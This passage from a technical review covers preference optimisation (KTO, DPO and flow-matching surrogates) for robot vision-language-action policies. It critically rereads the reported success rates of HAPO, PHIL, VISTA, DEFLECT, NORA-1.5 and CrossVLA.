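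The policy's actions in the last ten steps before each takeover count as undesirable. Its other actions, the operator's corrections and the expert demonstrations count as desirable. Ten steps last half a second at 20 actions a second, the rate of the real-robot demonstrations.

This rule requires no extra work from the operator, but it only approximates when things went wrong. If the gripper closed on air three seconds before the operator reacted, the rule labels the miss desirable and the harmless hovering afterwards undesirable. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives some reason to expect such cases. On held-out human data, a recent lack of progress predicted takeovers better than a single suboptimal action did. Predictions based on a suboptimal action were right only 11 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for random guesses. A robot can go without progress for much longer than ten steps.

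Corrections are rare, so Xia and colleagues filled each training batch with 50 per cent expert actions, 25 per cent corrections and 25 per cent undesirable actions. They also exempted the gripper token from the penalty on undesirable actions, because the gripper can be in the right state while the arm goes the wrong way.

### Learning from single labels with KTO

DPO cannot use unpaired labels, so HAPO builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a loss that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced for language models in *KTO* (2024). Its shape comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge uncertain outcomes against a reference point and that each further gain or loss affects them less than the one before.

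In KTO the outcome is the log-ratio $\rho=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and its value relative to a reference point $z_0$ is

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho-z_0)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is desirable,}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of $\lambda_y-v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. Training therefore raises the log-ratios of desirable actions above $z_0$ and lowers those of undesirable ones below it. KTO compares each action with $z_0$, whereas DPO compares the chosen item with the rejected one.

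In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the tuned policy from the reference. Computing it would require sampling from the policy at every step, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each situation in a batch with the output from the next one. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replace a negative average with zero. For a robot, this measures how much more probable an action has become in scenes where nobody recorded it. If training makes an action more probable everywhere, $z_0$ rises along with $\rho$ and the loss barely improves.

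In the original KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues pass no gradient through $z_0$, so it only shifts the point at which the loss levels off and does not pull the policy back toward the reference. Xia and colleagues, however, describe it as a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. Ethayarajh and colleagues also expect $z_0$ to fall quickly to zero when the policy has already had SFT on the same desirable data, which is close to HAPO's situation.

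The levelling off is useful when labels are unreliable. Suppose an example is labelled "desirable" but the policy gives it a very low implied reward, so that $\beta(\rho-z_0)=-5$. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so KTO gives the example's gradient about 38 times less weight than it would at zero. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair with a margin of −5 about twice the weight of a pair with a margin of zero. KTO thus mostly ignores labels that conflict with everything else the policy has learned, though Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. The protection against wrong labels is absent at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and they count as much as right ones.

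KTO matched or outperformed DPO on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it still outperformed DPO after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90 per cent of the desirable examples and reweighted the examples to compensate. They recommend giving the desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones.

### Token probability and physical error

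A preference loss acts on token probabilities, but a grasp's success depends on differences of millimetres, so the loss can fall without the grasp improving. If each of OpenVLA's bins is 0.2 millimetres wide, the policy can reduce the loss on an undesirable action by moving all its probability from token 130 to token 131. The robot then repeats the bad grasp 0.2 millimetres to one side and still misses the cup.

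*E0* (2025) argues that losses that ignore the distance between bins make policies more precise, because penalising near misses less leads to averaged, over-smooth movements. That argument applies to copying good actions, but when the aim is to get away from a bad action, an action close to it is no improvement.

HAPO weights each example by its physical error. Let $a_i$ be the recorded action and $a_i^\theta$ the action that the current policy predicts in the same situation, both as continuous numbers. Then

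$$l_i=\lVert a_i^\theta-a_i\rVert_1,\qquad w_i=\frac{l_i}{\sum_j l_j},\qquad \lambda_{D,i}=1-e^{-\beta_D w_i},\qquad \lambda_{U,i}=e^{-\beta_U w_i}.$$

The error $l_i$ is the sum of the absolute differences over the coordinates, and $w_i$ is the example's share of the total error in its batch. The constants $\beta_D$ and $\beta_U$ set how sharply the weights vary. A desirable action gets more weight when the policy's error on it is larger, and an undesirable action gets more weight when the error is smaller.

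In a batch of eight examples with both constants set to 5.5, for example, an example with average error has a weight of about 0.5, whichever label it carries. A desirable action has weight 0 if the policy already reproduces it exactly and 0.75 if its error is twice the average. An undesirable action has weight 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The paper gives no values for the constants, although they matter a good deal. With both set to 1, an average undesirable example would outweigh an average desirable one by more than seven to one.

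The weights do not fully correct the mismatch. When the policy shifts from token 130 to token 131, the undesirable example keeps almost its full weight because the predicted movement has barely changed. But the loss still acts only on the probability of token 130. It can penalise 131 only after new data includes cases where that action also leads to a takeover. HAPO can collect such data because it alternates between deployment and training, using the latest policy as the new reference each time.

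### Results on RoboMimic

Xia and colleagues first tuned OpenVLA on 300 demonstrations of four simulated tasks, then collected 50 trajectories with interventions for each task. They compared HAPO with two imitation methods, DAgger and Sirius; Sirius gives extra weight to human corrections. They also built their own versions of DPO, TPO and plain KTO.

| Success rate, per cent | Square | Coffee | Three-piece assembly | Stack three | Mean |
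|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (SFT) | 28 | 44 | 44 | 46 | 40.5 |
| DAgger | 28 | 42 | 36 | 50 | 39.0 |
| Sirius | 38 | 34 | 34 | 52 | 39.5 |
| DPO | 22 | 52 | 28 | 46 | 37.0 |
| TPO | 18 | 54 | 40 | 54 | 41.5 |
| KTO | 32 | 48 | 46 | 52 | 43.5 |
| HAPO | 32 | 60 | 46 | 54 | 48.0 |

The means are given as printed, but KTO's four results average 44.5, not the printed 43.5. The comparison with KTO tests the reweighting, and the correction reduces HAPO's lead from 4.5 points to 3.5. Nearly all of that lead comes from the coffee task.

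Every rate in the table is an even percentage, which is consistent with 50 trials per task. With that many trials, the difference between two of the means would have a standard error of about 5 points. HAPO's gain of 7.5 points over the base policy would be 1.5 standard errors, which is encouraging but could be due to chance. DPO, TPO and KTO would each differ from the base policy by less than one standard error.

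Chance could explain some of the large drops on single tasks. Success on three-piece assembly fell from 44 to 28 per cent after DPO, and success on the square task fell from 28 to 18 per cent after TPO. These drops are 1.7 and 1.2 standard errors, and a table with 24 comparisons against the base policy will contain a few of that size by chance.

The stronger sign of harm comes from π0-FAST, a version of π0 that compresses a chunk of actions into a short string of tokens. TPO lowered its success rate from 68 to 48 per cent on the coffee task and from 64 to 52 per cent on stacking. The average drop of 16 points is 2.3 standard errors if these rates also come from 50 trials each. HAPO instead raised the rates to 76 and 74 per cent.

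The way Xia and colleagues built the baselines may explain much of this. For DPO, they made the rejected actions by adding Gaussian noise to the base policy's predictions. The two actions in such a pair share a state, but the policy learns to avoid random jitter, which it seldom produces, instead of its real mistakes. They attribute DPO's result to these synthetic failures, so it is weak evidence of how DPO would perform with realistic pairs.

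The TPO baseline did use real mistakes. Xia and colleagues took its chosen and rejected samples from the interaction trajectories according to when the operator stepped in, and they attribute its instability to random sampling of the negatives. Samples drawn this way may start from different states, in which case the $\log Z$ terms in DPO's derivation do not cancel. The loss may then compare a good reach in one scene with a bad reach in another. GRAPE's own procedure, which repeats a task from a fixed start, might have done better on these tasks.

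### Changed scenes and retained skills

Xia and colleagues next changed the position of the peg in the square task, the background in the stacking task, and the texture of the blocks in the assembly task. They tuned the base policy on 20 trajectories with interventions from the changed scenes, mixed with 20 original demonstrations. They then tested the tuned policy in the changed scenes, and on the original tasks to measure what it had lost.

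| Success rate, per cent | Moved peg | Grey background | Wooden texture | Mean, changed scenes | Mean, original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (SFT) | 12 | 42 | 10 | 21.3 | 39.3 |
| DAgger | 18 | 46 | 4 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Sirius | 12 | 42 | 2 | 18.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO | 14 | 26 | 2 | 14.0 | 33.3 |
| TPO | 18 | 32 | 8 | 19.3 | 35.3 |
| KTO | 20 | 46 | 6 | 24.0 | 39.3 |
| HAPO | 26 | 46 | 12 | 28.0 | 45.3 |

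DAgger lost 8.7 points on the original tasks and gained only 1.4 in the changed scenes. DPO did worse on both. HAPO improved on both but still failed in 72 per cent of runs in the changed scenes.

On the original tasks, the standard error of a difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so HAPO's 14.6-point lead over DAgger is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 6-point gain over the base policy may well be. That gain came mainly from stacking, where success rose from 46 to 62 per cent, while success on three-piece assembly fell from 44 to 40 per cent. Plain KTO had the same mean success rate as the base policy, so there is little evidence that HAPO needed its reweighting to preserve old skills.

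### Results on a real arm

The real-robot task was to pick up a square piece and fit it onto a stick. Xia and colleagues trained the base policy on 100 demonstrations, collected 20 trajectories with interventions, and ran 20 trials per method in each setting.

| Success rate, per cent | Unchanged | Moved stick | Brown tablecloth | Green stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (SFT) | 65 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
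| DAgger | 65 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| TPO | 75 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| HAPO | 85 | 55 | 30 | 55 |

With 20 trials per method in each setting, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points, so the results from any single setting are weak evidence. Across all four settings, HAPO succeeded in 45 of 80 trials, TPO in 36, the base policy in 25 and DAgger in 22. HAPO's 25-point lead over the base policy is more than three standard errors, which makes it the firmest result in the paper. Its 11-point lead over TPO is only 1.4 standard errors.

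TPO also did better than the base policy in all four settings, so its losses in simulation are not a general property of the method. In two other real-world tasks, HAPO succeeded in 90 per cent of trials at hanging an object and 100 per cent at putting one in place. The base policy succeeded in 70 and 85 per cent, and TPO in 75 and 80 per cent.

### Same-state pairs from a takeover

A takeover can supply true pairs if the policy keeps predicting while the person steers. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL, a system built on this idea. The operator wears a headset that draws the path of the policy's next 30 actions, about 1.5 seconds of movement, over the real workspace, and takes control when the path looks wrong. During the correction, the policy still makes a prediction every ten steps, but the robot does not execute it. The last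 prediction shown before the operator hands back control counts as accepted. Each earlier prediction becomes a rejected chunk if the robot executes at least 30 more actions after it, and the first 30 of those actions become the chosen chunk. Both chunks start from the same physical state, without a reset.

The training loss compares the two chunks much as DPO does, but without a reference policy, and adds imitation of the original demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues tested it on four real tasks with 25 runs each, using a small policy that generates its movements from noise. Training with the preference loss averaged 54 per cent success, against 40 for imitation of the same corrections, a difference of about two standard errors. On X-VLA, a pretrained VLA, PHIL averaged 76.9 per cent and imitation 57.8. In that test, the imitation baseline learned from corrections made without the preview,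 so some of the gap may come from the data.

Preference training worked poorly when Jiang and colleagues mixed two episodes of early corrections, made with the preview, with three of ordinary corrections, made without it. The small policy then succeeded in only 0 to 20 per cent of runs, depending on the task. Imitation on the same mixture reached 36 to 60 per cent, and preference training on ordinary corrections alone had reached 16 to 48 per cent. The drop is far too large to be sampling error, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain it. Ordinary corrections often begin by backing away from an error, while early ones continue straight on with the task, so the mixture may have contained conflicting labels for similar states.

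Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, get more pairs out of each takeover by predicting the next $L$ states the robot would have reached. They assume that the person would prefer the same correction to the same rejected action in all of them, which becomes less reliable as $L$ grows. Their bound on the gap between the learner and the human has one term for states the pairs don't cover and another for wrong labels, so a good $L$ balances the two. HAPO's ten-step window is a similar compromise, since a short window can miss the cause of a failure and a long one leads to good actions being labelled as bad.

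Intervention data can also help without retraining the policy. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) describes a preference model that guides a frozen policy while it runs. Average success on four tasks rose from 69 per cent to 78.5 per cent with ten intervention episodes per task, and to 90.5 per cent with 50. Because the policy's weights never change, switching off the guidance restores the original behaviour.

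### Pairs from the camera image

VISTA, from February 2026, needs neither interventions nor new robot runs, because it builds its pairs out of existing demonstrations. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, designed it for a particular fault, in which a VLA relies on habits from its training data and pays too little attention to what the camera shows. They measure attention to the image, which they call visual conditioning, by how far the prediction for the $j$-th action token changes when heavy noise turns the image $o$ into $o'$:

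$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid o,q,a^{(<j)})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o',q,a^{(<j)})\big].$$

A value near zero means that the policy would have chosen much the same token without a usable image. Across 100 runs of OpenVLA on LIBERO's spatial suite, successful runs had higher values than failed ones, especially for the first few tokens of a chunk. This correlation does not show that low values lead to failure, because a run that has already gone wrong may produce images that the policy cannot use.

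Training starts from an OpenVLA model trained with SFT to predict eight actions at a time. For each moment in a demonstration, a point-tracking program follows points in the image over the coming frames, and Chen and colleagues draw 16 of the resulting tracks onto the current frame to show how things are about to move. The prompt asks for the actions that follow these tracks. The chosen item is the demonstrated eight-action chunk, and the rejected item is the chunk from another example in the same batch. Both are paired with the same annotated image because DPO requires the two items to share a situation.

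Chen and colleagues swap action chunks between neighbouring examples, so each chunk appears once as chosen and once as rejected. The rejected chunk is good behaviour for a different image. If training made a chunk more probable in every image, the margin would grow in the pair where it is chosen and shrink by about the same amount in the pair where it is rejected. The policy can therefore lower the loss substantially only by making its actions depend on the image. The pairs contain no failures and no information about which of two plausible grasps works better, which limits what the policy can learn from them.

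Tracks are not available when the robot is working, so in a last stage Chen and colleagues transfer the result to plain images. They freeze the DPO-tuned model as a teacher and train a copy of it on these images by SFT. An extra term rewards the copy when its internal vectors are similar to the teacher's for the annotated version of the same image. Visual conditioning rose sharply after DPO and fell slightly in this last stage, but stayed well above its starting level.

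VISTA raised average success on LIBERO from 76.3 to 79.4 per cent, with 500 runs per suite, and success rose in all four suites. The 3.1-point gain is about 2.4 standard errors. It is slightly larger than GRAPE's 2.7 points on the same benchmark, and VISTA needed no rollouts to achieve it.

These results depend on executing only the first four of the eight predicted actions before predicting again. When the robot executed all eight, the average still rose by 3 points, but success on the long tasks fell from 52.8 to 49.4 per cent, a drop of only about one standard error. Chen and colleagues suggest that success fell because VISTA had not raised visual conditioning for the later tokens in a chunk on those tasks.

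VISTA's final policy also had more training than the SFT policy it started from, which could account for some of the gain. Two comparisons on the spatial suite suggest that extra training does not explain all of it. Imitation on a mixture of plain and annotated images did worse than VISTA, despite using 100,000 training steps, more than VISTA's two SFT stages together. DPO followed by plain SFT, without the teacher, scored between the two.

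Chen and colleagues also used CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a policy trained in three environments attempts chains of five instructions in a fourth. The token-based OpenVLA improved only from 3.31 to 3.34 completed instructions per chain. The later OpenVLA with continuous outputs improved from 3.87 to 4.02, a gain of nearly two standard errors over 1,000 chains. DPO cannot train that version directly because it outputs a single chunk without a probability, so Chen and colleagues ran DPO on the token-based model and used it as the teacher for the continuous one.

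## Preference losses for policies with continuous actions

Other researchers tune the flow-matching policy directly, without VISTA's token-based teacher. They keep the DPO loss but replace the log-probability with the network's prediction error.

### Why the exact likelihood is expensive

The only randomness in a flow-matching policy is the noise it starts from. The probability density it gives to a chunk $A$ therefore depends on how common that noise was and on how far the flow spread neighbouring points apart, or pressed them together, along the way. With $c$ standing for the observation and instruction together,

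$$\log\pi_\theta(A\mid c)=\log p_{\text{noise}}(x_0)-\int_0^1\nabla\cdot v_\theta(x_\tau,\tau,c)\,d\tau.$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the path from the noise $x_0$ to $x_1=A$, and the divergence $\nabla\cdot v_\theta$ is the rate at which neighbouring points move apart.

To evaluate this, a program has to run the flow backwards from $A$ and add up the divergence at every step. For a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each, the divergence is a sum of 350 derivatives, and each takes roughly one extra pass through the network. Preference training would then have to differentiate through this whole calculation. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (McAllister, Ge et al., 2025) describes this as computationally prohibitive. A random estimate of the divergence takes less computation, but according to *πRL* (Chen, Liu et al., 2025), it is inaccurate with the few denoising steps that VLAs use.

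Chen and colleagues get an exact probability another way, by adding a little noise at each denoising step. Each step then has a known Gaussian density, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole path from noise to action chunk. This suits online reinforcement learning, where the policy has just generated the path, better than preference pairs, because a human correction or demonstration is a finished chunk with no denoising path.

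### Four errors instead of four log-probabilities

The surrogate likelihood reuses the flow-matching training loss. For a chunk $A$ and its noisy mixture $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$, this is the squared velocity error:

$$\ell_\theta(A)=\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,\tau,c)-(A-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2.$$

If the error is small, the network tends to steer noise towards $A$, so $-\ell_\theta(A)$ can stand in for $\log\pi_\theta(A\mid c)$ up to a constant. Putting it into the DPO margin gives a difference of four errors, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference:

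$$m=\beta\Big[\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(A_w)-\ell_\theta(A_w)\big)-\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(A_l)-\ell_\theta(A_l)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the reference has an error of 2.0 on both chunks, and tuning lowers the error to 1.8 on the chosen chunk and raises it to 2.3 on the rejected one. The margin is then $0.5\beta$. Training therefore pulls the velocity field towards chosen chunks and pushes it away from rejected ones.

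This loss came to robotics from video generation. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived it from an earlier version of DPO for diffusion models, which predict the noise in a sample instead of a velocity. The noise error equals $\tau^2$ times the velocity error, so a strict derivation replaces $\beta$ with $\beta\tau^2$, which is close to zero when the sample is almost pure noise. In their experiments, this weighting led to visual artefacts and to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better. They switched to a constant $\beta$ because it worked better for videos, and the robot versions use a constant $\beta$ too.

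The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on whether the code sums or averages the error over the numbers in a chunk. *DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum. Averaging instead would divide the margin by 350 for its π0.5 model on LIBERO, so $\beta=1$ with a sum has the same effect as $\beta=350$ with a mean.

### What the variational argument supports

The usual justification is that the flow-matching error is related to a lower bound on the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound. With a suitable weighting of noise levels, the average error $\bar\ell_\theta(A)$ equals minus this bound plus a constant. If $D_\theta$ is the gap between the bound and the true log-probability, then

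$$\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(A)-\bar\ell_\theta(A)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid c)}+\big(D_{\text{ref}}-D_\theta\big).$$

A lower error on an action can mean that the action has become more probable, that the bound has become tighter, or both. McAllister and colleagues consider both helpful for reinforcing a good action. The argument is weaker for the rejected chunk in a preference pair, because training can raise its error by loosening the bound without making the policy generate that chunk less often.

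Zhu and colleagues explain in an appendix that their margin equals the true DPO margin only if the average error differs from the exact negative log-probability by an offset that does not depend on the model, and so is the same for both policies. They don't claim that this holds, and describe the result as a surrogate with the same pairwise structure as DPO. They also estimate the average from a single draw of $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ per pair. Using the same draw for both chunks and both policies makes the difference less noisy, but some sampling error remains. *π\*0.6* (2025) is similarly cautious, saying that a related bound can be "roughly" motivated.

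*FlowCPO* (2026) shows that an unrestricted model that minimises the average flow-matching loss also reproduces the data distribution, and so maximises the average log-likelihood. This exact relationship applies to whole datasets, whereas DPO compares individual actions.

*When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (Han, Sun and Lin, 2026) gives an example where the surrogate fails for an individual action. A policy's outputs follow a circular Gaussian distribution in two dimensions, and a rotation of strength $a$ is added to its velocity field. The rotation moves points around the centre as they flow, but because the distribution is circular, no action's probability changes. The surrogate log-ratio at the centre nevertheless falls to about $-a^2/3$ with the paper's weighting, so for $a=1$ the central action appears to have lost 28 per cent of its probability.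 With the unweighted error common in robotics, the same calculation gives $-2a^2/3$, an apparent loss of 49 per cent for $a=1$.

Once a model has fully converged on a fixed dataset, weighting the error by $\tau/(1-\tau)$ provably removes the main source of discrepancy. During training, neither weighting guarantees a true likelihood.

An inaccurate surrogate can still be a good training signal. In small online reinforcement-learning tests with one-dimensional actions, Han and colleagues reached a reward of 0.995 even though the estimated log-ratios were off by 7.9 on average, a factor of about 2,700 in probability. With 32 dimensions, training with the plain error reached a reward of 0.910, while the weighting with stronger theoretical support reached only 0.209. Results on the robot are therefore better evidence for the surrogate than the variational argument is. The same caution applies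 to measuring drift, because a higher error on demonstrated actions does not prove that a flow-matching policy has become less likely to produce them.

### Pairs ranked by a world model

*NORA-1.5* was an early use of the four-error loss on a VLA. The model combines a token-based VLA with 3 billion parameters and a flow-matching network with about 400 million, and either output could be tuned. To build preference pairs, the policy proposes several five-action chunks for the same recorded observation, and the two automatic scores, alone or combined, rank them. This doesn't require running the robot.

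The score for progress towards the goal comes from a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see after a given series of actions. It compares the predicted image, in encoded form, with an image of the goal, which is either the end of the task or a subgoal five steps ahead. In the combined score, the distance from the demonstrated chunk has half the weight.

NORA-1.5's developers warn about the distance score. Many tasks have several good solutions, and the score penalises all but the demonstrated one. It also gives no guidance once the robot has left the demonstrated path, and they expect that it could make a policy collapse in unfamiliar states. They include it because the world model learned from limited data and its predictions are noisy. (Learned visual scores have a further weakness, in that strong optimisation can exploit their errors.)

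| Success rate, per cent | SimplerEnv, matched visuals | SimplerEnv, varied visuals | LIBERO | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 77.9 | 70.7 | 94.5 | 56.9 |
| World model, final goal | 76.4 | 72.5 | 95.0 | – |
| World model, subgoal | 78.7 | 72.2 | – | – |
| Distance only | 81.2 | 72.5 | 94.9 | 57.7 |
| Final goal and distance | 82.8 | 71.9 | 94.8 | 61.5 |
| Subgoal and distance | 79.0 | 73.0 | – | 70.0 |

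The distance score did well in simulation despite the warning. With matched visuals, it gained 3.3 points by itself, while the final-goal score lost 1.5. That loss came mostly from a task that requires moving one object near another without hitting obstacles, where success fell from 78.7 to 73.9 per cent. The final-goal score uses an image of the finished scene, so it does not penalise collisions along the way.

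The best gain on LIBERO was half a point. Even with 6,000 runs per policy, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

On the real arm, the distance score added almost nothing, which fits the warning. Using subgoal and distance together raised success from 74 to 91 of 130 trials, a gain of 13.1 percentage points, or about 2.2 standard errors. Most of the improvement was on unseen objects and instructions, where success rose from 46 to 62 per cent. The tuned policy also grasped the target in 7.0 chunks on average, down from 9.7.

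The real-arm comparison, however, used the token output and ordinary DPO, so its result is not evidence for the surrogate. The developers chose tokens because flow matching had worked worse on the arm, for which they had only 50,000 frames of data. The best scoring rule also differed between test beds, and the main results use a different rule for each. Choosing the rule on the same tests that measure the gain makes the gain look somewhat larger.

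### Pairs from old and new observations

DEFLECT gives stronger evidence that the four-error loss can teach a flow-matching policy something specific, in this case how to handle delay. Many robots keep executing one chunk while the network computes the next, so the new chunk is based on an image that is already out of date when it starts. If a cup is moving along a conveyor belt, for example, the gripper reaches for where the cup was. Zhu and colleagues measured 57 milliseconds per prediction for π0.5 on a fast graphics card and 152 on a slower one, or about two and five control steps at 30 steps a second.

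A recorded demonstration includes the later image. For each moment $t$, a frozen copy of the policy generates one chunk from the observation at $t$ and another from an observation one to four steps later, starting from the same noise. The chunk from the later observation is labelled as chosen. During training, both chunks are scored with the input the policy will have when deployed, so the policy learns to anticipate from an old image. The labels depend only on the timestamps, so some chosen chunks may work worse than the rejected ones.

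The full loss adds an SFT term on the demonstrated actions, with ten to fifty times the weight of the preference term. On Kinetix, a set of 12 fast simulated control tasks, training without the SFT term reduced average success from the starting policy's 86.8 per cent to 15.1 per cent. *FlowPRO* (2026) also adds an SFT term to its preference loss. Plain DPO, which has no such term, collapsed on a real robot.

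With the anchor, DEFLECT raised average success on Kinetix to 89.2 per cent, and success at a delay of four steps from 81.9 to 86.1 per cent. The baseline was VLASH, an SFT method that already allows for delay by predicting where the robot's own joints will be. Each delay was tested in over 12,000 runs, so sampling error is about half a percentage point.

Zhu and colleagues ran their most informative comparison on LIBERO with GR00T N1.7, another VLA with a flow-matching output. Each number in the table is an average over four suites, with 500 runs per suite.

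| Success rate, per cent | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 92.3 | 84.9 | 69.3 | 50.4 | 74.2 |
| More SFT on demonstrations | 91.7 | 85.4 | 75.6 | 62.3 | 78.7 |
| SFT including the chosen chunks | 95.2 | 90.1 | 80.6 | 65.8 | 82.9 |
| DEFLECT | 93.6 | 91.1 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 85.8 |
| DEFLECT, random labels | 92.5 | 83.8 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 75.1 |
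| DEFLECT, reversed labels | 85.0 | 72.0 | 55.1 | 36.5 | 62.1 |

At a delay of four steps, DEFLECT gained 22.7 points over the starting policy, but more SFT on the same demonstrations accounted for 11.9 of those points. Copying the chosen chunks without a preference loss added another 3.5, which leaves 7.4 points, about five standard errors, for the comparison with rejected chunks. At a delay of one step, copying beat DEFLECT by 1.6 points.

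The label tests show that the direction of the preference matters. All three versions used the same pairs, loss and amount of training, but reversing the labels lowered average success by 23.6 points. The surrogate therefore transmitted the preference to the policy, even if it is flawed as a likelihood.

The gain depended heavily on the starting policy. SmolVLA, a small VLA, started at 49.8 per cent and gained 10.5 points. π0.5, which had already been trained with delay-aware SFT, started at 95.5 per cent and gained only 0.7 points.

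On a two-armed robot running π0.5, DEFLECT completed 56 of 60 trials on two conveyor tasks, compared with 51 for VLASH and 37 for ordinary SFT. The lead over VLASH is about 1.5 standard errors. In a third task, hitting targets that pop up briefly, DEFLECT averaged 13.6 hits per trial and VLASH 10.4. Extra SFT accounted for much of the gain on GR00T, and these trials had no control with extra SFT, so they are stronger evidence that the whole procedure helped than that the preference term did.

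### Rereading CrossVLA's gains

*CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) applied DPO to both kinds of policy, using the surrogate for π0.5 and exact token probabilities for OpenVLA. For each LIBERO suite, Liu sampled about 200 pairs of action chunks from the SFT policy with added noise. Liu reports an average gain of 1.15 points for π0.5 and presents it as validation of the surrogate. The gain is relative to π0.5's published results, although Liu had also run the untuned policy in the same set-up as the tuned one.

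| π0.5 success rate, per cent | Published SFT | SFT, Liu's own run | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Object | 98.2 | 98 | 98 |
| Goal | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Long tasks | 92.4 | 94 | 94 |
| Mean | 96.85 | 98 | 98 |

The tuned and untuned policies scored identically in every suite, and each succeeded in 196 of 200 trials (50 per suite). The reported 1.15-point difference is therefore between two evaluations of the untuned policy, and the measured effect of DPO is zero. Liu also notes that the training loss fell steadily and the margin grew, but this shows only that the optimiser worked.

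In the OpenVLA experiment, the tuned policy did differ from Liu's own baseline. The tuned policy used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

| OpenVLA success rate, per cent | Published SFT | SFT, Liu's own run | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.7 | 72 | 74.7 |
| Object | 88.4 | 56 | 76.0 |
| Goal | 79.2 | 70 | 78.0 |
| Long tasks | 53.7 | 53 | 64.0 |
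| Mean | 76.5 | 62.75 | 73.2 |

The gain of 10.4 points is about 2.7 standard errors. However, the baseline was nearly 14 points below the published result for OpenVLA with SFT alone, and the tuned policy's mean is still 3.3 points below that result. Tuning exceeded the published figure only on the long tasks.

Liu attributes the low baseline to the decoding temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, the setting in these tests, the model draws each token in proportion to its probability. At a temperature near zero, it always takes the most probable one. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.9 for each of the seven numbers in an OpenVLA action, then at temperature 1.0 about 52 per cent of the robot's actions contain at least one less likely movement.

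This may affect the comparison between SFT and DPO as well as the absolute numbers, although the paper says it affects only the latter. If preference training only made the policy more confident, raising the probability of each best token from 0.9 to 0.95, the share of actions with all seven best tokens would rise from 48 to 70 per cent. Success could then improve without any change in which movements are most probable, and a lower temperature would have given the same benefit without training. Running both policies at a temperature near zero would show whether the comparison is affected.

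Temperature also fails to explain the whole pattern. Random slips should do most harm on long tasks, which give them more chances to occur, yet the long suite is the one where Liu's baseline matches the published result. (That baseline of 53 per cent can't come from 50 trials, as the table's caption has it, because it would mean 26.5 successes.)

The two policies were also tested with different random seeds, which fix the random choices in the simulation. The baseline ran only with seed 42, while the DPO result pools three seeds. Liu reports the seeds separately for another DPO-tuned version. On the object, goal and long suites, the same trained weights averaged 64 per cent with seed 42 and 72 per cent with the other two seeds. If seed 42 was unfavourable for the baseline too, part of the 10.4-point gain comes from the seeds.

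### How many trials a small gain needs

Using the same seeds, decoding and code for both policies removes these problems, but the test must also be large enough. At a success rate of 97 per cent, each policy needs about 1,800 trials for a gain of 1.15 points to equal two standard errors, but CrossVLA had 200. A gain of 10 points from 60 per cent needs about 190 trials of each policy, which is feasible on a real robot.

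A high starting success rate also limits how much improvement a benchmark can show. On the two suites where π0.5 already succeeded in every trial, no method could have raised its score. The benchmark can still reveal harm, but CrossVLA reports unchanged scores. With 200 trials of each policy and a success rate of 98 per cent, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, so tuning probably did not lower π0.5's success rate on these tasks by more than about 3 points.

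## Why training can make the preferred action less likely

When Liu tuned π0.5 in CrossVLA, the loss fell and the margin grew, but success stayed the same. Neither the loss nor the margin measures whether the chosen action became more probable. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of chosen to rejected probability changes from the reference, and very different policies can have the same ratio.

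### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a robot arm facing a cup can reach for the handle (the chosen action), reach for the rim (the rejected action), or pull back, which appears in no preference pair.

| Probability | Handle (chosen) | Rim (rejected) | Pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

Under both policies A and B, the handle is ten times as probable as the rim. With $\beta=1$, both have a margin of $\ln 10\approx2.3$ and a loss of about 0.095. Yet policy B pulls back 89 per cent of the time, and the handle, the preferred action, is only a third as probable as before training.

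The objective behind DPO, reward minus a KL penalty, does distinguish policy A from policy B. B's divergence from the reference is 0.57, compared with 0.26 for A, and B would be optimal only if the reward for pulling back were 1.9 higher than the reward for reaching for the handle. The data neither support nor rule out that difference, because no pair includes pulling back.

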